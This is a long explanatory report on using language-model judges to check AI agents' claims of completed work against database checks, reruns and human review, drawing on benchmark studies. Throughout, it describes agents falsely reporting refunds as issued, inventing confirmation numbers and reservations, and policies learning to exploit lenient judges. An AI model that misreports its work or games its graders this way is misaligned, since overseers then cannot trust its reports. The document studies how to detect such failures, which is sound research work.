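# Using language-model judges in place of expensive checks on AI agents' claims

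## What an expensive check settles and what a judge reads instead

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools: it queries databases, edits files, runs code and writes to customers. When it finishes, it usually reports what it did or what state it left things in. This report is called an agent claim. An expensive check tests the claim directly, by querying the system, rerunning the work or paying an expert to review it. Alternatively, a second language model, the judge, can read the record of the agent's work and decide whether the agent succeeded. The judge costs far less but is sometimes wrong. Researchers study how often judges err, whether they err on the same cases as the agents they grade, and how far a small number of expensive checks can correct a large number of judge verdicts.

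Consider three claims: "the refund was issued", "the backup can be restored", and "the new method gains three points".

For the refund, the transcript (the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, which some papers call a trajectory) contains the customer's request, the call to a refund function, the function's output, and the closing message. It does not contain the state of the account after the conversation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani calls this false success, a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. A database query detects the error whether or not the transcript shows it. Sometimes the transcript does show it, because the agent never made the call. It may not show a silent write failure,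 one of the test cases in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), in which the agent takes the action but the state does not change.

The transcript of a backup job contains the command, its exit code, and perhaps a file size and a checksum. These are evidence that a file exists, but they can't show whether it will turn back into a working system, because that hasn't happened yet. Finding out takes a restore test, in which someone loads the backup onto a spare machine, starts the service and looks at what comes up. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers backup tests in its chapter on contingency planning. One control, which ATO Pathways' *An OSCAL Control* reproduces, requires tests of both the reliability of the storage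 media and the integrity of the information. It suggests decrypting a random sample of backup files and comparing them with the same information at the primary site. Another, also on ATO Pathways, has organisations restore selected system functions from a sample of backups, with a sample size that depends on how much assurance they need. Restoring matters because a file can match its original byte for byte and still be useless on a server that runs an incompatible version of the database.

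The transcript for the three-point gain contains the code, the training log and a table of scores, and every number in it may be accurate. But it doesn't include repeat runs with other random seeds, because nobody made them. A seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so changing the seed changes the score. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then the difference between one run of the new method and one run of the old has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points, and chance alone will often produce a three-point gain. With ten fresh seeds for each method, the standard error of the difference falls to 2√(2/10), or about 0.9 points, and a true three-point gain would be easy to distinguish from chance.

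In *PaperBench*, OpenAI's test of whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) rerun the agent's code on a clean virtual machine, so that nobody mistakes numbers the agent typed into a file for numbers the code produces. They also consider it infeasible in practice to establish that code is correct without running it.

Looking at the final state does not settle everything, though. Sanayei and colleagues describe a personal assistant whose user wants a house-fund report updated with February's spending. The agent replies only that the report is updated. The saved report gives an Amazon total of $1,147, but the transcript shows that the account data the agent retrieved give $1,832.48. The transcript is also the place to check whether the agent consulted the right bank account before it reported the total.

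### What makes a check expensive

Part of the expense comes from hardware and waiting time. Starace and colleagues give each rerun a machine with a graphics processor and up to 12 hours, although the agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. A lighter version of their test grades the code without rerunning it. This cuts the cost of grading by about 85%, but its scores correlate only weakly with those from the full test (0.48 for the one model they compared). For software repairs, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running a project's tests can require a separate sandbox for every case, while judging a patch without running it takes little work but can be less reliable.

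Other checks are risky because they act on the system they examine. Calling the refund function again to see whether it works may refund the customer twice. A restore test pointed at the wrong server overwrites live data with an older backup. The usual solution is to run the check on an isolated replica, which someone has to build and keep current.

Some checks are expensive because they take hours of expert time. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert needs 12 hours to grade one replication attempt, which costs $1,200 at an assumed $100 an hour. Their judge, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, graded an attempt for about $66 at March 2025 prices, but less accurately. Some experts charge much more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. The cost gap can also be much wider. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*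 (2026), which studies models that listen to recordings of voice agents, gives a rough internal estimate that three human raters need about 35 hours to score a weekly batch of 100 five-minute sessions, while two model judges can do it for a few dollars.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

The simplest kind of judge, the transcript judge, only reads. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the accompanying context (the task, a rubric, a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge therefore has to guess if the deciding fact is in neither x nor C.

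Advani's judges need only a simple prompt, which contains the full transcript of a customer-service conversation and asks whether the agent completed the user's task. The judge returns a true-or-false value for "completed" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani converts these into a suspicion score, which is one minus the confidence if the judge answered "completed" and the confidence itself if it did not. For example, a judge that answers "completed" with confidence 0.9 gives the claim a suspicion of 0.1. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold and flags every claim that scores above it. The reference answer comes from a separate program that compares the final database with what the task required.

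More elaborate judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one at Microsoft Research for agents that operate websites. A first model call writes the rubric from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores a rubric in the same call tends to fit the criteria to the agent's behaviour. The system then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and scores each criterion using its most relevant screenshots. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the system relies on the screenshot. Rosset and colleagues found that models writing rubrics often add requirements that the task never stated, so an agent that did exactly what the user wanted loses points.

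Their judge produces two results. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, over the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full process credit but fails on outcome. For claims like the three above, the outcome is what counts, since an agent can pursue a refund flawlessly and the bank can still decline it.

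A judge with tools can investigate a claim itself. The judge described by You and colleagues works in a loop: it chooses a check, adds the result to its earlier findings, and either runs another check or gives its verdict. In the judge that Sanayei and colleagues built at Scale AI, one model searches the state and the transcript and proposes findings, such as "the stored goal is $20,000". A separate step fetches the cited source and tests each finding against it, and a verdict of success requires at least one finding that passes this test. If the judge queries the refunds table, it has in effect carried out the expensive check, but it may still query the wrong record or misread the result.

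A judge costs more to run when it checks more than the agent's final response. Sanayei and colleagues ran five judges, all using the same model, on 100 personal-assistant episodes. The judge that read only the final response cost $76 in total. Three judges with tools cost between $235 and $388, and one that compared snapshots of the environment cost $2,058.

A fixed program, by contrast, runs without a model. In *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote such programs for web tasks. Each program reads the state of the service before and after the agent's work and returns pass, fail or unknown. The median check took 0.58 seconds, compared with 20.69 seconds for a model judge with access to the same interfaces. Writing a program with DeepSeek's Flash model cost a median of 1.7 cents and paid for itself after about 12 checks. With the Pro model, it cost a median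 of 7.7 cents and paid for itself after about 10. For citation checking, *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that model judges cost around 100 times as much as rule-based tools.

A program keeps applying its writer's assumptions even when they are wrong. One task in *AgentProofBench* required the agent to leave an item's existing status unchanged when making its edits. The status was "Active" when a model wrote the checking program, and the model hard-coded that value. In a later case the status was "Dormant", and the program rejected agents that correctly left it alone.

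### Error rates, and which class is "positive"

A judge can make two kinds of error: passing a false claim or flagging a true one. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims it passes. Sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, or one minus the false acceptance rate. The false alarm rate is the share of true claims it flags. Specificity is the share of true claims it passes, or one minus the false alarm rate.

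Take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and a judge with the following record.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 40% of false claims (its false acceptance rate) and flags 10% of true ones (its false alarm rate). If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 150, and only 60 of those flags (40%) are right. Of the 850 claims it passes, 40 (4.7%) are false. Its verdicts are correct on 870 of the 1,000 claims, whereas a judge that passed everything would be correct on 900.

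For that reason, papers seldom rely on plain accuracy. Many report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement. Here the judge and the truth agree on 87% of claims. Two raters who flagged 15% and 10% of claims at random would agree on 78%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.41. For judges that give a score, a common measure is AUROC, the chance that the judge scores a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The judge in the table, which only flags or passes each claim, has an AUROC of 0.75 if ties count as half.

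How far to trust a flag depends on how common false claims are, as well as on the judge's error rates. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, the same judge flags 12 of them and 98 true ones, so 11% of its flags are right. If 500 are false, 86% of its flags are right, but 31% of the claims it passes are false. *HALLMARK* reports the same effect for citations, and concludes that model judges are useful mainly where errors are common or where a human reviews the flags afterwards.

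Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Sanayei and colleagues treat an unmet criterion as the positive case, and Advani treats a false success as the positive case, so for them a false positive is good work that the judge flagged. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write checking programs, counts valid solutions as positives, so its false positives are bad work that passed the check. Rosset and colleagues appear to do the same. For the judge in the table, the "false positive rate" is 10% if false claims are the positive class and 40% if true claims are. Ning and colleagues use "false acceptance" instead, which is hard to misread.

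### What the verdict is for

Whether this judge is good enough depends on what someone does with its verdicts.

If they want to accept or reject a single claim, the number that matters for a passed claim is the 4.7%, together with what a mistake would cost. A customer whose refund never arrives will probably complain, but a backup that cannot be restored may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. At 4.7%, a check that costs one dollar pays for itself if an undetected false claim would cost more than about $21, provided the check catches the error in time. False alarms also do harm, especially when the verdict goes straight back to the agent. In one of Ning and colleagues' runs, a program wrongly rejected an assignment of issues to the correct team. The agent then moved two of them to the wrong team, and the program accepted that.

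They may instead want to know what share of an agent's claims is false. Individual mistakes then matter much less, because missed false claims and flagged true ones offset each other. A judge that made 40 mistakes of each kind would still estimate the rate at exactly 10%. The judge in the table overestimates it by five points because its 90 false alarms outnumber its 40 misses. It also understates changes. If the true share of false claims doubled from 10% to 20%, the share it flags would rise only from 15% to 20%. Someone who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct its estimate. Audits measure those rates by running the expensive check on a sample of claims that the judge has also scored.

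The third use is training. The model being trained (the policy) produces many attempts, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *SWE-RM* (2025) does this for coding agents, using model scores instead of test runs, partly because test suites, the expensive check here, are noisy and give sparse feedback. It finds that, besides picking the best of several attempts, a good judge must separate correct from incorrect work and give scores that match how often the work is correct.

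Training can work fairly well despite random errors in the judge's verdicts, but consistent errors do much more harm. Suppose a passed claim earns the policy 1 and a flagged claim 0. With the judge in the table, true claims earn 0.9 on average and false ones 0.4, so the policy still does better by doing the work. But 0.4 is an average over many kinds of false claim. Sanayei and colleagues warn that a judge that accepts agents' accounts as true may reward convincing but false reports of success, and that policies can learn to exploit it. If the judge passes 95% of the false claims that include an invented confirmation number, those claims earn 0.95 on average, so the policy does better by inventing confirmation numbers than by issuing refunds. As it invents them more often, the 40% pass rate measured on false claims before training no longer holds.

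## Judges scored against the state of the system

A program that reads a system's final state can grade both agents and the judges that assess them. Advani published the main test of this kind in June 2026. It mostly uses tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service desk for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent responds with messages and tool calls. A run earns a reward of 1 if the final database matches the one the task's reference solution would produce, and 0 otherwise. Advani collected 9,876 graded transcripts from the benchmark's public leaderboard, covering eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of the transcripts.

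An agent that fails may still admit it, so Advani sorted the failures by their closing messages. One text pattern matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". Another matches admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failure that matches only the first pattern counts as a false success, and one that matches only the second counts as an honest failure. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person who checked 200 failures by hand agreed with the patterns' labels on 91.5% of them. This person judged only how the agent closed the conversation, and relied on the benchmark for whether the task had failed.

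False successes made up 6% of all transcripts and 36% of failures. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. The share was 45% in airline, 47% in retail and 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer has some control of the system and can check the agent's work. Advani offers this only as a possible explanation for the low share, since the telecoms figure rests on 15 cases in a single domain.

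In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated email, shopping and payment apps. When they finish, they report "success" or "fail" in a database field, so Advani did not need text patterns to identify their claims. Unit tests then check the state of the apps. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. They reported success 2,014 times, and the tests contradicted 1,425 of those reports. These false reports and 454 honest reports of failure make up a set of 1,879 transcripts, all from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

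### Five judges on tau2-bench

Advani had models judge 295 tau2-bench transcripts, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Five models judged them under five prompts: one gave the full transcript, one left out the closing message, one removed all of the agent's prose, one provided a checklist of things to verify, and one told the judge to go through the transcript turn by turn. Three of the models also judged with the full task specification, including the list of expected actions. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones.

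| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent prose | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

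No setting had an AUROC above 0.65. With about 100 transcripts of each kind, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the differences within the table could be noise. The best of the 28 results is also likely to be slightly inflated by chance.

The last row is the strongest evidence against the judges. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the database, so its tool calls determine the final state. A careful reader could settle most cases by comparing the transcript with the list of expected actions. Yet the specification raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.632 and did not change Llama's. Advani cut tool arguments to 200 characters and tool outputs to 300 when preparing transcripts for the trained classifiers described below. If the judges read the same shortened text, they lacked some of the deciding details, which could explain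 the result.

The AppWorld result, a best AUROC of 0.54, is much weaker evidence about judges. The three judge models saw only the sequence of API calls and, in some prompts, the task instruction. Half of the 200 transcripts were false successes and half were honest failures, so all the tasks had failed. A judge that correctly rejected them all with equal confidence would score 0.5. A judge also isn't needed to identify the honest failures, because those agents had already written "fail" in the database. A test of whether judges can catch false claims on AppWorld would have to include some true claims of success.

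### Confident closings as a false cue

Advani attributes the poor scores to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence of finished work. When the judges compared false successes with honest failures on tau2-bench, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, meaning they tended to rate the honest agents as more suspect. The three judges whose scores Advani broke down rated transcripts with admissions of failure 0.27 to 0.36 more suspicious, on average, than transcripts with claims of completion.

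It makes some sense for judges to rely on the agent's closing words, because "I'm transferring you to a human" is good evidence that the agent hasn't finished the task. The comparison also can't explain why judges fail to separate false successes from true ones, since both tend to end with the same confident phrases.

Removing the closing message is a better test, and it raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.03 across the five judges. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC fell. When everything the agent said was removed, leaving only customer requests, tool calls and tool outputs, the best judge still scored only 0.605. If confident wording were the main obstacle, these scores should have risen much more. The judges seem to have had at least as much trouble working out whether the tool calls were the right ones.

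The clearest evidence that a false closing message can sway judges comes from Advani, who took 50 transcripts in which an agent failed and said so, and had GPT-4o rewrite only the final message to claim success. In one of them, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund had gone through and would arrive in three to five business days. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 rewritten transcripts. The false message alone therefore changed about a quarter of the verdicts.

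Advani proposes that judges on AppWorld, which has no closing messages, are impressed by long, complex sequences of calls. The support for this is thin, since false successes had more calls than honest failures on hard tasks (51 against 34) but fewer on easy ones (23 against 37). Honest failures also tended to include repeated attempts to place an order and restarts after the final report, which would make most readers suspicious regardless of length. Reminding judges that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires changes raised GPT-4o's score from 0.39 to 0.54 but lowered Llama's from 0.51 to 0.38.

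### Small classifiers trained on the same transcripts

Advani also trained simple text classifiers to separate false successes from true ones. The main one counts words and pairs of adjacent words, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and feeds the result to a set of decision trees. It takes about a millisecond per transcript, compared with about four seconds for a judge. When this classifier and the best judge each flagged the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong.

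These two percentages come from different mixes of transcripts. The share of transcripts that are correctly flagged as false successes equals both recall × prevalence and precision × flag rate, so prevalence equals precision × flag rate ÷ recall. That gives a prevalence of about 7% for the classifier (0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72) and about 45% for the judge (0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13). If 45% of transcripts are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of transcripts can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct.

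Even in a fair comparison, the judge still performs poorly. At the threshold Advani used, it flagged 13% of false successes and about 8% of true ones. If the ratio between those rates held where only 7% of transcripts were false successes, a judge that flagged 10% of transcripts would find about 16% of the false successes, and about one flag in nine would be correct.

The classifier's 72% is probably too high as well. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve for each class and that the AUROC is 0.94, which Advani measured by splitting transcripts at random, so the training data included other runs of the same tasks. On tasks the classifier had never seen, the AUROC was 0.83, for which the same calculation gives about 45%. On new tasks in a familiar domain, the comparison is therefore closer to 45% against 16%. The classifier is still well ahead, but about two thirds of its flags would be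 wrong.

Scores fall further when a classifier moves to a new domain. Classifiers trained on airline transcripts and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70, because they depend on the vocabulary of the domain. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, a linear version recovered to 0.83, while the decision trees fell to 0.54. Switching to transcripts from an unfamiliar model family lowered scores much less, to an average of 0.91. A new refund desk therefore has to run a few hundred expensive checks before it can use such a classifier, because false successes are rare and the sample needs enough of them.

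The training is also somewhat circular. Advani's definition of a false success requires a phrase of completion, while a true success may lack one because the right outcome in some tasks is to refuse. A classifier can therefore gain by separating "it's done" from "I can't do that", and its strongest features include "has been", "successfully" and "I cannot". When Advani tested for this, masking the 30 strongest features lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939, and training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.924. The signal does extend beyond the closing message, but the earlier turns also show whether the agent acted or refused, so the test does not rule out the shortcut.

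The classifier also did poorly on the 50 rewritten closings. Each is a false success, because the agent confidently announces success on a task it failed. The classifier's probability of false success was above 0.5 on only 10 of them, so it missed the other 40. Advani counts the 10 as errors, but they were the correct answers.

### When tau2-bench marks a true claim as false

A reward of 0 does not establish that the agent's claim was false. Suppose an agent refunds a customer who is ineligible under the airline's rules, then tells the customer that the refund has been processed. The claim is true because the refund is in the database, but the task has failed. The transcript counts as a false success because the text patterns do not compare the message with the tool calls. A judge that passes this transcript has assessed the claim correctly but missed the task failure.

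Sometimes the rules don't make clear what the agent should have done. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined 50 airline tasks and found seven with more than one defensible answer. The airline's rules forbid changes to basic economy flights, but they allow upgrades from basic economy and changes to flights in other cabins. They don't specify whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy booking and then change it. Some agents did this and others refused, but the benchmark accepts only one of the two responses. In another task, all 12 runs by three models failed because the agents interpreted a compensation rule more strictly than the person who wrote the reference answer. Cao found no affected tasks in retail, where the tools block most ambiguous actions.

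The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected many tasks. Barres, a tau2-bench author, dates the release of tau3-bench, which includes community task fixes, to 18 March 2026. According to Cao, tau3-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven ambiguous ones. It did not change the airline's rules, and two tasks that depend on the same clause about upgrades now have opposite answers. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* also lists known faults in 24 of the original tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, and *SABER* (2025) released a corrected version of that benchmark after finding annotation errors.

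Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 112 tau2-bench runs by the model Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's verdict was wrong on 11. Eight of those were successes that it had marked as failures. In their main example, the customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answers $708, and the final database and all five tool calls match the reference. The run fails because the program searches the reply for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. (They file this under retail, although it concerns flights.)

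Eight of the 112 runs (7%) were wrongly failed, which makes this error about as common as false success itself. At the same rate, about 290 of the 895 failures in Advani's 4,029 retail transcripts would really be successes. Agents that have done the job usually say so confidently, so most of these 290 would be counted among the roughly 420 retail false successes.

Mislabeling could substantially lower the judges' measured scores. If a share m of the supposed false successes are actually true ones, the judge can't tell them from other true successes better than chance, and the measured AUROC is (1 − m) × A + 0.5 × m, where A is the score on correct labels. A measured 0.64 would then mean a true score of 0.71 if m is one third, or 0.92 if m is two thirds. The 0.92 figure is unreliable because it extrapolates from a single agent and eight cases. *Veritas* (2026) ran equivalent solutions through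 the checks for 146 airline and banking tasks, and the checks rejected none of them, which is evidence against such mislabeling. But without a fresh audit of Advani's 616 false successes, it is uncertain how badly the judges fail on tau2-bench.

Faulty reference answers may also explain some of the classifiers' lead. Unlike a judge, a classifier trained on the benchmark's grades can learn that runs of a certain task always fail, whatever the reason. But judges given the full task specification had the same answer key as the grading program, faults included, and still scored no better than 0.632.

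The program also passes runs that it should fail. *Veritas* found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, usually a sign that the agent should refuse. If an agent does nothing on such a task but tells the customer that a refund is on its way, it passes a check of the database alone, and Advani's method counts the transcript as a true success. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer who asks to return two orders and is transferred to a human before the agent has returned anything. The run passes because the reference solution also leaves the database unchanged.

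### Newer judges and plainer evidence

Advani's judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with stronger ones, so the 0.65 ceiling has been shown only for models up to Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 itself did better on phone tasks, where it saw screenshots. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), it agreed with human graders on 78 to 87% of runs.

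Judges also do better when the transcript plainly lacks the action the agent claims. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally identify such cases, for instance in a task where the agent had to email a new employee and attach the company handbook, but it gives no rate. The same paper describes a booking agent that announced a confirmed reservation it had never seen on screen, then created two real calendar events with the flight times and a reservation number. A judge that treated those events as confirmation would have been relying on something the agent made up.

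The wording of the question can greatly affect a judge's scores, even when the fact is visible in the transcript. *Write Once, Check Many* (October 2026) asked a 31-billion-parameter judge whether agents in older tau-bench transcripts had broken a rule against cancelling retail orders. With one wording of the rule, the AUROC was 0.75. With a paraphrase, the judge gave all 152 transcripts the maximum suspicion score, so the AUROC was exactly 0.5. A judge with tools to inspect the system no longer has to infer the system's state from the transcript.

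### A program and a judge on the same 120 desktop tasks

Comparing a judge with the state-reading program can't show how often the program itself is wrong, so *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with human grading. Human annotators graded 120 completed tasks by agents that operate desktop software such as spreadsheets, photo editors and browsers. A checking program matched their verdict on 113 tasks (94%), and a language-model judge matched it on 95 (79%). Agreement with the annotators on individual requirements within each task was closer, at 97.3% for the program and 92.2% for the judge. A task has about seven requirements on average and fails if any one of them does, so small error rates add up.

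The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the relevant steps, then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more. It still missed small errors. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent cells but typed both words into one cell. The result looks almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells finds the error. In terminal tasks, an error message may have scrolled out of view.

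The program reached 94% agreement with the annotators after repairs. An earlier version agreed with them on 85% of the same 120 tasks, six points better than the judge. To find the faults, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easier tasks and compared the program's verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on at least one point in 159 tasks, and the program was wrong in 76 of these. An automated procedure then revised the checking code in up to three rounds per task and fixed 68 of the 76.

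One of the faults involved a task in the photo editor darktable. The agent imported three images, rated them and tagged each one, as required. The checking program looked for the tag definitions in library.db, but the current version of darktable keeps them in data.db. The program treated the resulting query error as a missing tag and failed the correct run on four of its ten requirements. It would have avoided this if it had returned "unknown" for failed queries, a third verdict that the checking programs of Ning and colleagues can return.

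So the judge was useful for finding mistakes in the program that outperformed it. However, this method misses tasks on which the judge and the program make the same mistake. The comparison also favours the program somewhat, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that a program could not fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. A judge with a screenshot might well be the better choice for such tasks. They also don't separate false acceptances from false alarms, so readers cannot use the 95 out of 120 to calculate the probability that a passed claim is false.

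Checks for command-line work have the same problems. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks in a terminal and runs tests on the result. Its maintainers revised 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) attributes 16 of the revisions at least partly to mismatches between the instructions and the tests. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes one task whose instructions specified a PostgreSQL query while its tests required Spark SQL. An agent that followed the instructions and truthfully said so would fail the tests.

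These tests can also be too lenient. *Veritas* took the reference solutions for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and made 133 altered runs from them, some by removing the last quarter of the script and others by removing the last line that had an effect. The official tests accepted 44 of these runs. Of those, 34 still met every requirement because the missing part wasn't needed, but the other ten should have failed.

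### How 77.6% agreement can mean almost nothing

Checks and judges can both err, and a high rate of agreement between them can be falsely reassuring. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) show why in *AgentLTL*. They gave three models tools to list folders and read files, and asked them where certain functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. A program then checked whether every file path and name in the answer had appeared in a file the agent had opened. The program reads the transcript rather than the final state, and it tests whether the answer is supported, not whether it is correct. A judge built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the same transcripts and decided whether they supported every claim in the answer.

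The program and the judge agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 transcripts, but Cohen's kappa was only about 0.09. The program passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%. Two raters who passed answers at random at those rates would agree on 75.4% of them, almost always because both rejected the answer. Kappa is calculated as (0.776 − 0.754)/(1 − 0.754).

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the approximate counts.

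| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes | 47 | 354 | 401 |
| Program rejects | 76 | 1,440 | 1,516 |
| Total | 123 | 1,794 | 1,917 |

Nearly all the agreement between the judge and the program is on the 1,440 answers that both rejected. Of the 123 answers the judge passed, the program rejected 76. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the program's test as necessary but not sufficient, because such a judge would pass only answers that the program had also passed.

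Much of the disagreement between the judge and the program comes from what each counts as support. The program passes a refusal such as "I don't know" because it contains no names to look up. When the prompt told agents to refuse unless they had evidence, refusals made up 92% of the passes for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the three models. The program also passes an agent that opens the wrong file and then names that file as the answer. But it rejects an answer if any name in it never appeared in an opened file, even when the name is incidental to the claim.

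Under the ordinary prompt, agreement between the judge and the program was 97.8% for Qwen3.5-397B and 97.5% for Gemma-4-31B, and both methods rejected almost all of these two models' answers. The program passed about half of the answers from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, which left more room for disagreement. Agreement on that model's answers was 53.9% under the ordinary prompt and 48.0% under the stricter one.

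## Judges scored against human reviewers

Programs can grade a simulated refund desk because its designers know the right final state in advance, which isn't possible for much of the work that agents do on the open web. For example, the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 within 200 miles depends on that day's listings, so somebody has to look at what the agent saw. Researchers who test judges on such tasks therefore have people review the transcripts and treat the reviewers' verdicts as the reference.

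*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) was the first benchmark of this kind for web agents. Six experts read the agents' actions and reasoning in 1,302 transcripts, alongside screenshots, and labelled whether each agent had achieved its goal. The agents ran on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best of the 12 judges tested was GPT-4o given a text outline of the final page. It passed 83% of the successes, but its precision (the share of passed transcripts that were successes) was only 69.8%. All 12 judges ran on models from early 2025 or before, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

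The low precision partly reflects how often the agents failed. In a breakdown by Rosset and colleagues, the experts marked only 27% of the transcripts as successes. At that share, the best judge's figures imply that it accepted about 14% of the failures. But many of the failures were easy to spot. In 707 transcripts the agent ran out of steps before it finished, and 94% of those were failures. If the judge rejected nearly all of those failures, most of its wrong acceptances were among the 283 failures in which the agent stopped by itself, and it accepted as many as 45% of them. The 45% figure is probably more relevant for checking agents' claims of completion.

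Many of the mistakes came from the judge accepting the agent's own account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row, wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and claimed that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning.

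The benchmarks' checking programs made the opposite mistake, passing only 55.9% of the successes, though their precision was 83.8%. One program rejected the reply "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it required the bare name of the park. On WebArena, one of the five task sets, the programs and the GPT-4o judge both rated the Qwen2.5-VL agent slightly higher than the GPT-4o agent, whereas the experts gave the Qwen agent a success rate of 33% and the GPT-4o agent 42%.

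### How the Universal Verifier grades a transcript

Rosset and colleagues built a rubric-based judge, the Universal Verifier, that writes its rubric before it sees the transcript. In one example task, the agent has to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The rubric has three criteria: identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent may go without further permission.

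Another model call then checks whether any criteria depend on each other, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake. In another task, the agent had to report the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname. It wrongly chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for how it looked up Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria apply only under a condition. If the user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight and no direct flight exists, the criterion about the price is left out of the score.

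The judge scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's written actions alone and then with the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. In the face-wash run, these included one from near the middle for identifying the product and the last one for the purchase. A difference between the two scores can reveal something the agent made up or misread. The face-wash agent lost a point for writing "Caron" where the screen showed "Cardon". In a subtler case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

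A separate pass checks for side effects because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and it also added the sensor to the shopping cart. Side effects like this reduce the process score somewhat and almost always make the outcome a failure. The judge decides the outcome in a separate final step. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

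### Error rates beside two older judges

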